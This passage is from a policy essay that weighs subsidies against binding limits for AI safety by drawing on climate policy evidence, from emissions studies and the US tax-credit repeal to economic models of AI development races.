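Even the lower shares would be a partial success for incentives. Solar panels are now cheap enough that large solar farms keep 80% of their expected growth without the credit in Bermel's simulation, though onshore wind keeps only 47%. Decades of support in several countries made solar power cheaper, and Congress can't undo that by repealing the credit. But cheap solar power didn't protect the power plant rules, which had produced the deepest emissions cuts in the simulation of the old policy.

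### Does talk of competition win support?

Advocates of the competitiveness frame might reply that the Inflation Reduction Act was too closely identified with the climate. Bermel says it was "built, sold, and attacked" as a climate investment. Appealing to jobs or to rivalry with China might have made it more popular.

A poll of 800 likely voters by the centrist Democratic think tank Third Way supports this idea. Respondents were more supportive of investing in clean energy when told that it would make the United States more competitive with China (*How to Talk About Clean Energy and China in 2024*). But Third Way was looking for messages that Democrats could use, and it asked about spending money, which is easier to support than a limit.

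Experiments that randomly assign different messages are less encouraging. A preliminary paper by Park (2024) compared economic and security arguments for American climate policies that favour domestic producers. Neither argument raised overall support, and support fell among people very concerned about the environment. Gainous and Merry, in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, compared three security arguments. The one about dependence on foreign energy had the strongest effect, but it raised support among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats.

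A message like that could still help pass a law. If it raised support by 6 points among Republicans and lowered it by 6 among Democrats, overall support in an evenly divided country would stay the same. But if a bill already has nearly every Democratic senator and needs four Republicans, the trade may be worth making. It becomes a bad trade if the lost Democrats would have campaigned to keep the law strict.

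Findings from climate experiments may not apply to AI, because the parties' positions on AI are less settled. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe showed Americans different arguments about an AI arms race with China, including an appeal to stay ahead, and then asked them about military investment and cooperation with China. They did not ask about safety rules.

A better test of the competitiveness frame would adapt the experiment in Mause, Dietz and Dotzauer's *Green Industrial Policy and Public Opinion*. That experiment, with 9,000 people in France, Germany and the United States, varies whether the government justifies a green subsidy by the economy, the climate, technological leadership or geopolitics. An AI version could use the same reasons, with harm prevention in place of the climate. Researchers should measure support for a tax credit for safety research separately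 from support for a power to block dangerous models, since a message that raises support for the credit may not raise support for the power to block.

### Who would campaign for stricter AI rules?

In climate policy, subsidies mostly went to companies that competed with polluters. A solar manufacturer gains when a carbon price makes coal more expensive. Many AI safety incentives would instead go to the frontier developers. Arbel's research credit, for instance, would pay the same labs that a later law would restrict. The credit might make them better at safety, but it wouldn't create a rival industry that benefits from restricting them.

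Incentives for outside testing fit the theory better, because auditors would profit from a law that required more testing. They would have less reason to support a ban on a whole class of models, since they couldn't sell audits of banned models. Auditors who depend on a few large developers for income may also be reluctant to annoy them.

Insurers have more money and political experience. Compulsory incident reports and common safety standards would help them set prices. But an insurer that considers AI too risky can refuse to cover it, which is easier than lobbying for a law.

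A developer with strong safeguards is most likely to support rules it already meets. For example, a developer that spends heavily on testing for biological risks has a commercial reason to want every competitor to do the same, but no such reason to want a limit on how powerful the next model can be.

These groups are also small beside the companies they would have to oppose. American investment in clean energy reached $245 billion in 2025, 16% more than investment in fossil fuels, according to the Roosevelt Institute, yet wind and solar still lost their tax credits. Britain's government estimated in 2024 that the country's AI assurance companies contributed about £1 billion a year to the economy, while a single large AI data centre can cost several times as much. Hospitals, banks and other customers could add political influence, but safety is only one of many things they want from government.

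Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that many people who build AI openly worry about its dangers, whereas few people in the fossil-fuel industry acknowledged the climate problem for much of the climate movement's history. Some of these worried AI builders are also about to become very rich.

### Leicht and the bargain over state laws

In his essay *The Flood*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects employees of frontier developers to receive large windfalls as their companies go public, and many to spend some of the money on AI policy. He worries that nearly all of that spending will go through a handful of advocacy groups with similar tactics.

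His main example is Trahan and Obernolte's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, the draft would have given developers preemption, a block on many state AI laws.

Leicht thought the safety gains were real, but prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had promoted a tax credit for safety research the year before, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the groups believed that public concern was growing and would lead to a better bill later. He also points to the broad alliance they had joined to defeat an earlier attempt to stop states from regulating AI. It included child safety campaigners, labour unions and populists, most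 of whom would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on frontier models.

Sequencing policies is difficult because a coalition that forms around one policy may not support the next. The alliance was good at blocking a moratorium on state laws, but it couldn't easily move on to negotiating a federal safety law. A coalition built around tax credits might instead be unable to resist weaker rules if Congress offered more credits in exchange.

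Whether the bargain was worth taking depends on what the states would otherwise have done. A federal version of existing state laws would protect people in states that had none. But states have passed limits that Congress wouldn't, and preemption would have prevented them from passing more. That would be a major loss if California or New York would soon have gone further. The Democratic gains in November make the decision to wait look better than it did when Leicht wrote. A better bill still has to become law, however, and Leicht thought the June draft was very unlikely to pass.

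Leicht is more concerned about how other politicians will interpret the attack on Trahan. A legislator who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the alliance about copyright or privacy may decide to stay quiet. He wants several independent groups, with different arguments for different audiences, because a bill that needs 60 Senate votes has to appeal to people who agree on little else. On this view, competitiveness is a useful argument with only some legislators. Leicht admits that money has limits too. Supporters of the safety advocate Alex Bores spent about $19 million on his congressional primary in New York, and he lost.

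### Is there time for a sequence?

Carbon prices came 5 to 18 years after earlier climate policies, which is a very long time in AI. Second Thoughts recommended building organisations and public support patiently, but warned that either safety work would have to move faster than climate policy did or regulation would have to slow AI down. It also doubted that safe AI would ever become cheaper than unsafe AI, as solar power became cheaper than coal. If so, complying with a binding limit will still cost something later, though better tests could reduce that cost.

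The earlier comparison of incentives with a binding limit ignored delay. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% with no policy, 0.8% with incentives and 0.4% with a binding limit, and that campaigners who refuse incentives would win the limit in four years. Accepting incentives for those four years lowers the total risk by about 0.8 percentage points. But each further year without the limit adds about 0.4 points, so the gain is gone if incentives delay the limit by two years. At these rates, starting with incentives lowers the total risk only if the limit takes less than one and a half times as long to arrive as it would have without them.

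Starting with incentives and adding binding limits within 18 years breaks even with a 12-year campaign for binding limits alone, but if that campaign could succeed in two years, the sequence would have to finish in three. If AI is becoming more dangerous each year, the acceptable delay is shorter, because the extra years come when the risk is highest.

Climate policy also allows for some catching up. In the model by Luo and colleagues, a government that starts late can still meet its emissions goal by charging more for carbon, but a stricter AI law passed after a catastrophe can't undo the catastrophe.

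AI policy may move faster, however. Companies that test AI need skilled people and computing power, but they don't have to replace a country's power stations. California passed a weaker law, SB 53, only a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047.

Peng's advice to plan the later stage from the start suggests a way to shorten the wait. Congress could pass both stages in one law, with a tax credit for outside testing now and a ban, starting on a fixed date two years later, on releasing models that fail. Developers would have time to prepare, and auditors would have a reason to expand before the ban began. Opponents would have to pass a new law to stop the ban, rather than block one. The combined law would be harder to pass than a tax credit alone, and developers would spend the two years lobbying for a postponement.

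## What green industrial policy did to emissions

Starting with incentives makes sense only if they reduce some harm before binding limits take effect, and climate policy has a long enough record to check whether they do. Green industrial policy can make clean technology cheaper and expand clean energy without lowering emissions. (The AI equivalent would be cheaper safety methods and more safe systems without a lower risk of disaster.) Wind and solar power grew fivefold worldwide over the past decade, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new energy in 2025*, but coal also grew by 6%, oil by 9% and gas by 21%.

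### Why more clean power may not mean less coal

Suppose a country uses 100 units of electricity a year, 60 from coal and 40 from clean sources. A subsidy then pays for solar farms that produce another 20 units a year.

| Demand after the solar farms open | Coal power without them | Coal power with them | Change from the original 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (flat) | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| 120 (growing) | 80 | 60 | 0 |

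Whether demand is flat or growing, coal power ends up 20 units lower than it would have been without the solar farms. The country burns a third less coal than before if demand is flat, but if demand grows by 20 units, the solar farms supply the growth and coal use stays the same.

Researchers can measure a subsidy's effect by comparing emissions with what they would have been without it, but to see whether the problem is shrinking, they need to compare emissions with their starting level. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so a country with steady emissions keeps adding to global warming, even if those emissions would have been much higher without the subsidy.

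The subsidy can also achieve less than the table shows. If the grid can't carry 5 of the 20 units to users, operators switch off some panels (curtailment) and coal plants supply those 5 units instead. People may also use more electricity if it is cheaper.

With a binding limit, the cost is uncertain instead. If the law caps coal power at 40 units, the country burns the same amount of coal whether demand is 100 or 120. But if demand is 120, it has to add 40 units of clean power rather than 20, or use less electricity, and either could be expensive.

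In 2025, the world's power system was much closer to the case of growing demand. Newsday, citing the energy think tank Ember, reports that clean generation grew by 887 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) and demand by 849. Meeting new demand therefore took about 96% of the new clean power and left only 38 terawatt-hours to replace fossil fuels. Majid's *Solar curbs fossil fuel reliance on global electricity demand* reports that fossil-fuel generation fell by 0.2%, its first fall since the pandemic year of 2020. This was still an improvement on earlier years. The University of Sussex's *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains made by renewables* says that power-sector emissions had kept rising after the 2015 Paris Agreement because demand grew faster than wind and solar power.

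### What hundreds of estimates show

Economists judge a past policy by comparing actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has collected these estimates in two papers.

The first, *The effects of climate policies on emissions* (2025), covers about 450 estimates from 187 studies. It converts the results into annual percentage changes in emissions relative to a scenario without the policy. The median effect was about −5% a year, but the estimates varied widely. Subsidies, carbon taxes and permit markets were all highly effective, according to a summary by the news site RegFollower.

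So subsidies can make emissions lower than they would have been even while emissions rise. If emissions would have risen from 100 to 107, a policy that makes them 5% lower leaves them at almost 102. The median also covers only the policies that economists chose to study. There may be a dozen papers on a famous carbon tax and none on an obscure rebate scheme that failed.

The second paper, *What makes climate change mitigation policies work?* (2026), is a meta-analysis that looks for patterns across 336 published estimates from 121 studies. It found that economic policies, regulations and information policies cut emissions by comparable amounts. Economists normally count both taxes and subsidies as economic policies, so this doesn't show that a subsidy works as well as a tax. The estimated effect of some policies, including carbon taxes, grew over time, and transport policies cut emissions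 less than policies in other sectors.

The meta-analysis also identifies technology neutrality as a key influence on how well a policy works. A neutral policy rewards any way of cutting emissions instead of a technology that officials have chosen. Green industrial policy usually lacks this advantage because it favours particular technologies, and it often also dictates the country where companies must make them. National income, oil prices and exposure to trade explained little of why results varied. The researchers suspect that enforcement and administrative competence matter more, but they couldn't observe either directly.

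Evidence on heavy industry is harder to interpret. *Do industrial decarbonization policies deliver?* (2025) examines more than 700 policies in 150 countries between 1990 and 2020. The policies reduced industrial emissions, and each one's effect lasted 4 to 19 years. Most of the reduction came from strategic plans and from a category that combines payments, finance and taxation. Because that category includes both rewards and charges, it's unclear which of them reduced emissions. The evidence for grants was inconsistent, and payments and transfers were sometimes associated with higher emissions.

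### Large falls usually followed a mix of policies

In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) searched for sudden large falls in emissions, without assuming where or when they would find any, and then checked which policies had started or become stricter at about the same time. Most studies instead start with a policy and estimate its effect. Their policy data covered about 1,500 measures in 41 countries from 1998 to 2022, and they searched buildings, electricity, industry and transport separately.

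A recession or a mild winter can also reduce emissions. Stechemesser and colleagues therefore estimated each country's expected emissions from its economic output, population, weather and existing trend, and used other countries as a comparison group. An algorithm then searched for years in which emissions fell well below the expected path. It found 69 such drops, averaging about 19%. Of these, 63 occurred within two years of at least one new or stricter policy, and 70% of those 63 occurred within two years of two or more.

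In the electricity sector of developed economies, subsidies alone never coincided with a large fall in emissions. Every policy mix that did included some form of pricing, such as a carbon tax, a permit market or a cut in fossil-fuel subsidies. In developing economies, subsidies alone accounted for 67% of the successes in electricity, but the percentages imply that this was two cases out of three. Subsidies did better in buildings, where they were slightly more common than other policies among the successes in developed economies. In transport, a third of the successes in those economies combined subsidies with pricing.

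Like subsidies, bans and phase-outs in the buildings sector did better alongside other policies. They were associated with a fall in emissions of about 32% as part of a mix, but only 13% alone. Taxes were the exception, achieving as much or nearly as much alone as in a mix. The results therefore don't show a simple split between limits that work and incentives that don't. A ban on new gas boilers, for example, doesn't affect existing boilers, whereas a tax on gas affects how much everyone uses.

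Britain had one of the most successful policy mixes. In 2013 it introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations. It also paid for renewable power, tightened air pollution standards and announced that it would phase out coal plants. Power-sector emissions dropped sharply in 2015 and 2016. INET Oxford's *Lessons for the US* estimates that emissions would have been about 44% higher without these policies, which means the policies cut them by about 30%. Britain's existing gas plants helped because they could run more when coal became expensive.

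Some of that fall may have reappeared elsewhere. British power stations were then part of the EU's permit market, so a coal plant that closed left permits that a factory in another country could use. Stechemesser and colleagues would record the fall in Britain but not necessarily the offsetting rise. (The EU began cancelling part of the surplus in 2023, which makes this less of a problem now.)

### What the search for sudden falls leaves out

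The INET Oxford article reports only one large fall in emissions in the United States, of about 8.2% in transport from 2008, following a mix of subsidies, tax incentives and vehicle standards. It found none in electricity or industry. Yet carbon dioxide from American power stations fell by around 40% between 2005 and 2020, as gas and then wind and solar power replaced coal. The article's method looks for sudden breaks from a country's own trend, so it will mostly miss a gradual decline like this one. It also detects only breaks above a minimum size, between 4.5% and 13%, so a policy that didn't match a break may still have reduced emissions.

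The most important omission for green industrial policy is the slow fall in the cost of technology. Legal Planet's *What policies lead to greenhouse gas emissions declines?* argues that a two-year window can't capture this, or the political changes that subsidies may bring about. Germany's solar law of 2000, for example, helped make panels cheap enough for much poorer countries to buy 20 years later. A longer window would solve only part of the problem, because if cheap panels reduce emissions everywhere, a comparison between countries won't show the benefit.

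The method could also attribute falls in emissions to policies that did not cause them. If governments had spread 1,500 measures evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, each sector in each country would have had a new or stricter policy roughly every three years. Many of the 69 falls would then have occurred close to a policy change by chance. Stechemesser and colleagues tested the falls in several ways, so there is good reason to believe that emissions dropped, but less reason to be sure which policy caused each drop.

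Together, even the successes reduced emissions by just 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes, or about 2 to 5% of one year's global emissions from fossil fuels. If all 41 countries repeated the average success once in every sector before 2030, they would close only 26% of the gap between the emissions countries have promised and the Paris targets.

### Could subsidies alone be enough?

Few countries have come close to the cuts that net zero requires, so we can't tell from the past whether subsidies alone would achieve them. Luo and colleagues, cited earlier on the cost of delaying a carbon price, used GCAM-USA, which models energy use in each American state in five-year steps. They compared five paths, and *Policy Sequencing Towards Long-Term, Deep Decarbonization* (Peng, 2026) gives the dates.

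| Path | Years with subsidies | Years with a carbon price | Carbon price in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price only | None | 2025–2050 | Baseline |
| Subsidies only | 2020–2050 | None | None |
| Subsidies, then an early carbon price | 2020–2030 | 2035–2050 | 11% above baseline |
| Subsidies, then a late carbon price | 2020–2040 | 2045–2050 | Up to 40% above |
| Interrupted subsidies, then a late carbon price | 2020 and 2030–2040 | 2045–2050 | 67% above |

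Peng reports that steady subsidies would bring US energy-related carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 to 32% below their 2015 level, while interrupted subsidies would bring them to 24% below. Part of this decline would have happened without the subsidies, since emissions had already fallen by about 9% by 2023, before the Inflation Reduction Act had much effect.

After 2030, each extra dollar of subsidy reduces emissions by less, because clean technology is already cheap and many of the buyers a discount could persuade have switched. Subsidies also don't make fossil fuels more expensive, so oil and gas consumption stays high in many parts of the economy. In the main scenarios, subsidies alone don't achieve deep emissions cuts by 2050.

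Luo and colleagues write in their abstract that subsidies alone "do not dramatically reduce future emissions", and in Peng's account, the paths that reach an 80% cut in emissions include a carbon price. A university press release by Clark, *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy Transition*, can easily give the impression that incentives are enough, because it says that with consistent incentives the economy can reach an 80% cut by mid-century. It also says that the world can't stop climate change without policies that penalise polluters.

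How far subsidies can cut emissions depends on how much they reduce the cost of clean technology. When the model assumed faster innovation, the later carbon price could be lower. Forecasters have underestimated solar power many times, so the model may be too pessimistic about subsidies. It also covers only the United States and leaves out any emissions that cheaper American technology would prevent abroad. It tests subsidies and carbon prices only one after the other, although using them together has the best historical record.

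### American emissions before and after the repeal

Rhodium Group projects US greenhouse gas emissions every year under the policies then in force. In 2024, when the Inflation Reduction Act and the Biden administration's pollution rules were in place, it expected emissions in 2035 to be 38 to 56% below their 2005 level. After Congress cut back the act's tax credits, King, Kolus and colleagues (2025), in *Taking Stock 2025*, expected them to be 26 to 35% below it. McCarthy, in *Trump is slowing climate progress. Here’s how much*, points out that the worst case in the 2024 projection was better than the best case in the 2025 one. The projections differ by 12 to 21 percentage points, or roughly 0.8 to 1.4 billion tonnes a year.

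Only part of this is due to the tax credits. King and colleagues also assumed that the government would repeal its greenhouse gas limits for power plants and vehicles, and they accounted for new tariffs and growing electricity demand from AI data centres.

They estimated the effect of the limits separately, for 2040. With the tax credits cut back but the limits still in place, emissions would be 35 to 53% below the 2005 level. Without the limits, emissions would be 26 to 41% below that level, a difference of 600 to 800 million tonnes a year. The estimates are for different years, so subtracting this difference from the 2035 gap wouldn't give the effect of the credits. But the limits clearly mattered a great deal, though news reports about the end of the Inflation Reduction Act can leave the impression that the subsidies alone were cutting emissions.

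The latest report, *Taking Stock 2026* (Kolus, King and colleagues, 2026), projects that emissions in 2040 will be 27 to 41% below the 2005 level, almost the same as the earlier projection. In the short term, the expiring credits are speeding up construction because developers are hurrying to qualify. Kolus and colleagues expect developers to add 48 to 50 gigawatts of solar, wind and battery capacity a year until 2030, close to the record set in 2025. They expect power-sector emissions to fall by 22 to 27% between 2025 and 2030.

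Future emissions depend on the prices of gas and clean technology. If gas is expensive and clean technology is cheap, developers add 53 gigawatts of renewable capacity a year in the 2030s, and emissions keep falling. If gas is cheap and clean technology is expensive, they add 3 gigawatts of renewables and 16 of gas a year, and power-sector emissions rise by 4% over the decade. Electricity demand is about a fifth higher in 2040 than in 2025, mostly because of data centres. As in the 100-unit example, this growth can use up the new clean power, and with the federal limits gone, little prevents gas from supplying the rest.

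### China's emissions have stopped rising

China built clean industries on a far larger scale. *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that the country's carbon dioxide emissions in the third quarter of 2026 were 3.1% lower than a year earlier. Solar, wind and nuclear plants produced 110 terawatt-hours more electricity, more than twice the growth in demand, and coal power fell by 3.3%. In September, 67% of the cars and half of the heavy trucks sold were electric.

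China's emissions rose by 2% in the first quarter of 2026 as grid operators wasted more wind and solar power. Coal power grew again in the second quarter, even though China had more solar panels and wind turbines and demand was growing more slowly. Myllyvirta's *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026) attributes this to wasted wind and solar power, the construction of new coal plants, and a power market that still favours coal. Subsidised factories had made the solar panels, but electricity market rules helped determine how much coal the panels replaced.

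Total emissions still fell by 1% in the second quarter, because the conflict with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and China's oil use dropped by 9%. Industrial policy also contributed, because people could drive their electric cars more and leave their petrol cars at home, so travel could increase while fuel use fell. Over the first half of the year, electric vehicles replaced more oil than the United Kingdom consumed. But Myllyvirta found that electric vehicles and public transport couldn't explain the full drop, so people must also have changed their behaviour in other ways.

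China's emissions were down by an estimated 0.5% in the first nine months of 2026. They have been roughly flat or falling since March 2024, and fossil-fuel power generation fell by 56 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Renewable energy sets global record* (2026). This is a major change for a country that produces about a third of the world's fossil-fuel emissions. But it took about 15 years of subsidies, which may be longer than AI policy has, and China's emissions in 2024 were still higher than when the subsidies began.

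Several things besides clean industry have helped China's emissions level off. A construction slump has reduced the production of steel and cement, which emits a lot of carbon dioxide, and the economy has slowed. China also set quotas for carmakers rather than relying on subsidies alone. Stechemesser and colleagues matched a large fall in China's industrial emissions in 2016 to regional permit markets, lower fossil-fuel subsidies and more finance for energy efficiency.

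China is building coal plants at close to a record rate. The average plant runs for fewer hours and earns less, which suggests that clean power is weakening the coal industry, as supporters of green industrial policy hope. But subsidies for clean power don't close the plants, which could run more if electricity demand grew faster again.

### The global total

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that the world will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year, 0.4% less than in 2025. Emissions may not actually fall, since Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Emissions are falling in China, the United States and the EU but rising by 4.4% in India. With deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use included, the total is a record 43.3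 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion.

*Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, estimates that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will prevent another 0.5 billion tonnes of emissions in 2026. That offsets about two thirds of the increase that rising energy demand would otherwise have caused. On these figures, demand would have added about 0.75 billion tonnes, and clean technology alone would have left a rise of about 0.25 billion. Clean technology therefore doesn't fully explain the small projected fall in emissions. The most obvious candidate for the rest is the oil shock, which helped to cut emissions from oil by 1.9%.

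Clean technology still prevents substantial emissions. Modern Power Systems reports an International Energy Agency estimate that clean technology installed since 2019 avoids 3 billion tonnes a year. Industrial policy isn't responsible for all of that, because the estimate counts every solar farm, whether the developer built it for a subsidy, to meet a legal requirement, to avoid a carbon price or because it was the cheapest option. But far fewer solar farms would have been the cheapest option without decades of public support.

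Growth in total carbon dioxide emissions has also slowed, from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% a year in the past decade. CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew over the past decade while significantly reducing their fossil-fuel emissions, up from 22 in the decade before. Corinne Le Quéré, who led the Global Carbon Project's analysis of clean technology, thinks faster deployment could "turn the tide on global emissions within a few years". At the current rate of emissions, the world will use up its remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming in less than four years.

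## Whether paying for safer AI displaces dangerous AI

A solar farm can reduce emissions because its electricity can replace electricity from coal. AI safety work doesn't usually replace dangerous AI in this way. Training a model to refuse questions about growing pathogens, for example, adds a safeguard to the same powerful model, and someone who gets past the safeguard can still use the model's knowledge of biology.

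A better comparison from the energy industry is the scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's smoke. A subsidy for scrubbers makes coal plants cleaner without closing any, and it may keep some open by removing a reason to shut them. Similarly, paying for AI safety could make each model less dangerous while encouraging developers to build more powerful models.

The capability that makes a model useful often also makes it dangerous. Although GPT-5 has far more safeguards than GPT-2, a 2019 model, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe because GPT-2 can't help anyone design a weapon.

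### When a subsidy can redirect research

Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the way profits steer researchers towards one technology rather than another. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues worked out when a temporary subsidy for clean research could prevent an environmental disaster. In their model, companies combine a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable and fossil energy, and scientists choose which to improve. If the two inputs are substitutes, scientists earn more by improving whichever is already ahead. Dirty technology starts ahead, so all the research goes into it, its use keeps growing and the environment eventually collapses. A subsidy can attract scientists to clean technology until it takes the lead, after which they keep working on it even if the subsidy ends.

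The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between the inputs when their relative price changes. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if below 1. Suppose a company has $100 to spend on clean and dirty inputs that cost $1 each and buys 50 of each, and then a subsidy halves the price of the clean input.

| Elasticity of substitution | Clean units bought | Dirty units bought |
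|---|---|---|
| 3 (substitutes) | 160 | 20 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 83 | 59 |

If the inputs are substitutes, the company buys far less of the dirty one. If they are complements, it uses part of its savings to buy more of the dirty input than before.

A temporary research subsidy can prevent the disaster only if the elasticity is above a certain threshold and the environment is in good enough condition at the start. The threshold in the model depends on how much production relies on machines rather than labour, and if machines account for a third, it is 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, the subsidy still moves all research to clean technology, but use of the dirty input keeps growing with the economy, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the government has to intervene permanently. Below 1, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on research, and the only way to avoid disaster is to stop economic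 growth.

They think strong substitution is realistic for energy. Even then, the best policy in their model combines the research subsidy with a carbon tax, because the subsidy changes future technology while the tax reduces pollution now. Delaying these policies also makes the transition slower, because dirty technology gets further ahead.

### Safer models and safer features

The AI market contains both substitutes and complements. Customers can often replace one company's model with another's, so Arbel's proposed credit for users of certified systems could lead a business to switch from a careless developer to a careful one. If the main danger is that a model makes mistakes in the customer's own work, switching reduces the risk, much as replacing coal with solar power reduces emissions.

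Catastrophic risks depend less on market share. If certified models took 90% of the market, mistakes in hospitals and banks might fall a great deal, but a terrorist who wanted help with a pathogen would choose a model from the other 10%. A customer's choice of supplier also does not directly affect what a developer does with powerful models inside its own laboratory. But a developer that loses customers has less money to train its next model, so displacement could reduce these risks indirectly.

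Within a single model, safety and capability are often complements. A bank won't let an AI agent move money until the agent can resist attempts to trick it. Once the agent can, the bank may give it access to more accounts, and the developer earns more money to spend on a stronger successor. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is a real example. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the technique, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell to the public.

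Eyal-Cohen and Arbel designed their tax credit to leave capability research as profitable as before. If safer models are easier to sell, however, the credit could make capability research more profitable. That may be acceptable, because if a safeguard reduces the risk from each use of a model by 90%, total risk falls as long as use grows less than tenfold. But if developers respond by building a more dangerous model, the 90% figure no longer applies.

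### What happens when computing power gets cheaper

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developed a model of this problem. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning a prize, such as leadership of the market, while a disaster hurts everyone and leaves nobody with the prize. Two equations describe what the computing power achieves:

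*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^*α* · *p*^(−*θ*)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the computing power used for performance and safety. *B* and *A* measure how productive that computing power is, while *β* and *α* measure how quickly the results improve as it grows. Performance is *p*, and *s* is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of safety. *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves, so a high *θ* means a large safety tax.

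Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a developer with safety odds of 9 to 1 quadruples its spending on both performance and safety. Performance doubles, and the safety odds change by a factor of 4^(*α* − *θβ*).

| *θ* | New safety odds | Chance of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.7 to 1 | 92.7% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 6.4 to 1 | 86.4% |

In the last case, the developer spends four times as much on safety, yet its system becomes more dangerous. To stay at 90%, it would have to spend eight times as much. A bigger safety budget is therefore weak evidence of lower risk if the performance budget has grown too.

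These figures show only how safety scales when a developer increases spending on both activities in the same proportion, not what competing developers would choose. To study those choices, Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find equilibria, in which no developer can do better by changing only its own spending. They checked their conclusions across many combinations of inputs but didn't prove them mathematically.

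When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, which is 1 in the example, and less likely if *θ* is smaller. A government that subsidises data centres for its whole AI industry could therefore raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the safety tax.

A very large subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of safety as high as the government likes. Other developers can barely compete, so the subsidized developer no longer has to put performance first and can spend its cheap computing power on safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the risk. The benefit of a very large subsidy also depends on the developer wanting performance only in order to win. If it values more advanced AI for its own sake, it may keep pushing ahead even when its rivals are no longer a threat. Few governments would choose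 to hand one company control of such a powerful technology.

When one developer is better at turning computing power into performance, the government has to decide whether to subsidize the leader or the laggard. If safety becomes much harder as performance improves, helping the leader is better than helping the laggard, because a wider lead lets the leader be more careful. But with a high enough *θ*, a moderate subsidy to either does more harm than no subsidy. If the safety tax is low and every developer could cause a disaster, helping the laggard is better, because a wider gap would push the laggard to neglect safety.

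The fourth result matters most to anyone who wants to reward careful companies. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, subsidising that developer is better than subsidising the others. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful often increases the risk, because the less careful rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer's own safety work may not make up for it. The leading AI companies all employ safety teams and publish safety policies, so the best of them may be only somewhat more careful than the rest.

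All four results concern subsidies for computing power that the developer can use as it likes. Arbel's research credit would pay only for safety work, which should be better, though Jensen and colleagues didn't test such a credit. In their model, a developer collects the prize only if there is no disaster, so safety makes winning more valuable. Raising its chance of winning by 10 percentage points is worth 5% of the prize if the chance of avoiding disaster is 50%, but 9% if that chance is 90%. Developers could therefore respond to safety research by racing faster, which would offset some of its benefit.

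They suggest that future research study contracts that give developers cheaper computing power in return for committing to a certain level of safety. Such a contract would combine an incentive with a limit on the company that accepted it, as long as someone could measure the level of safety.

### More safety research in a faster race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how much of the benefit a faster race might take away. He models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Each lab wants to finish early because a lead improves its chance of winning the market. A catastrophe would destroy all three businesses, but each lab counts only a third of the risk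 its own speed adds.

When the labs race, they spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with other ways of dividing the computing power, including a rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint profits.

| What the labs do | Share spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe |
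|---|---|---|
| Race | 5% | 75% |
| Race | 25% | 53.6% |
| Follow a common rule that delays them by at most 12 months | 5% | 47% |
| Follow a common rule with no limit on delay | 5% | 5.8% |
| Follow a common rule with no limit on delay | 25% | 4.1% |

The inputs are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk. The 75% figure and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule still reduces it to 3.8%. Comparing the policies is more informative than any single percentage, although the comparison also depends on the model's assumptions.

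If the figures were right, increasing the safety share from 5% to 25% would be very worthwhile, since it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 21 percentage points. But the labs also respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which shortens the period to about 16 months. In the model, delay is useful because it gives safety researchers more time. Once they have removed much of the danger, an extra month removes less, so a lab has less reason to wait.

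Something similar happens if safety research becomes 25% more productive, as it might with a successful research subsidy. If the labs kept to their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan reports with more productive safety research, the speedup cancels 26 to 34% of the reduction in risk.

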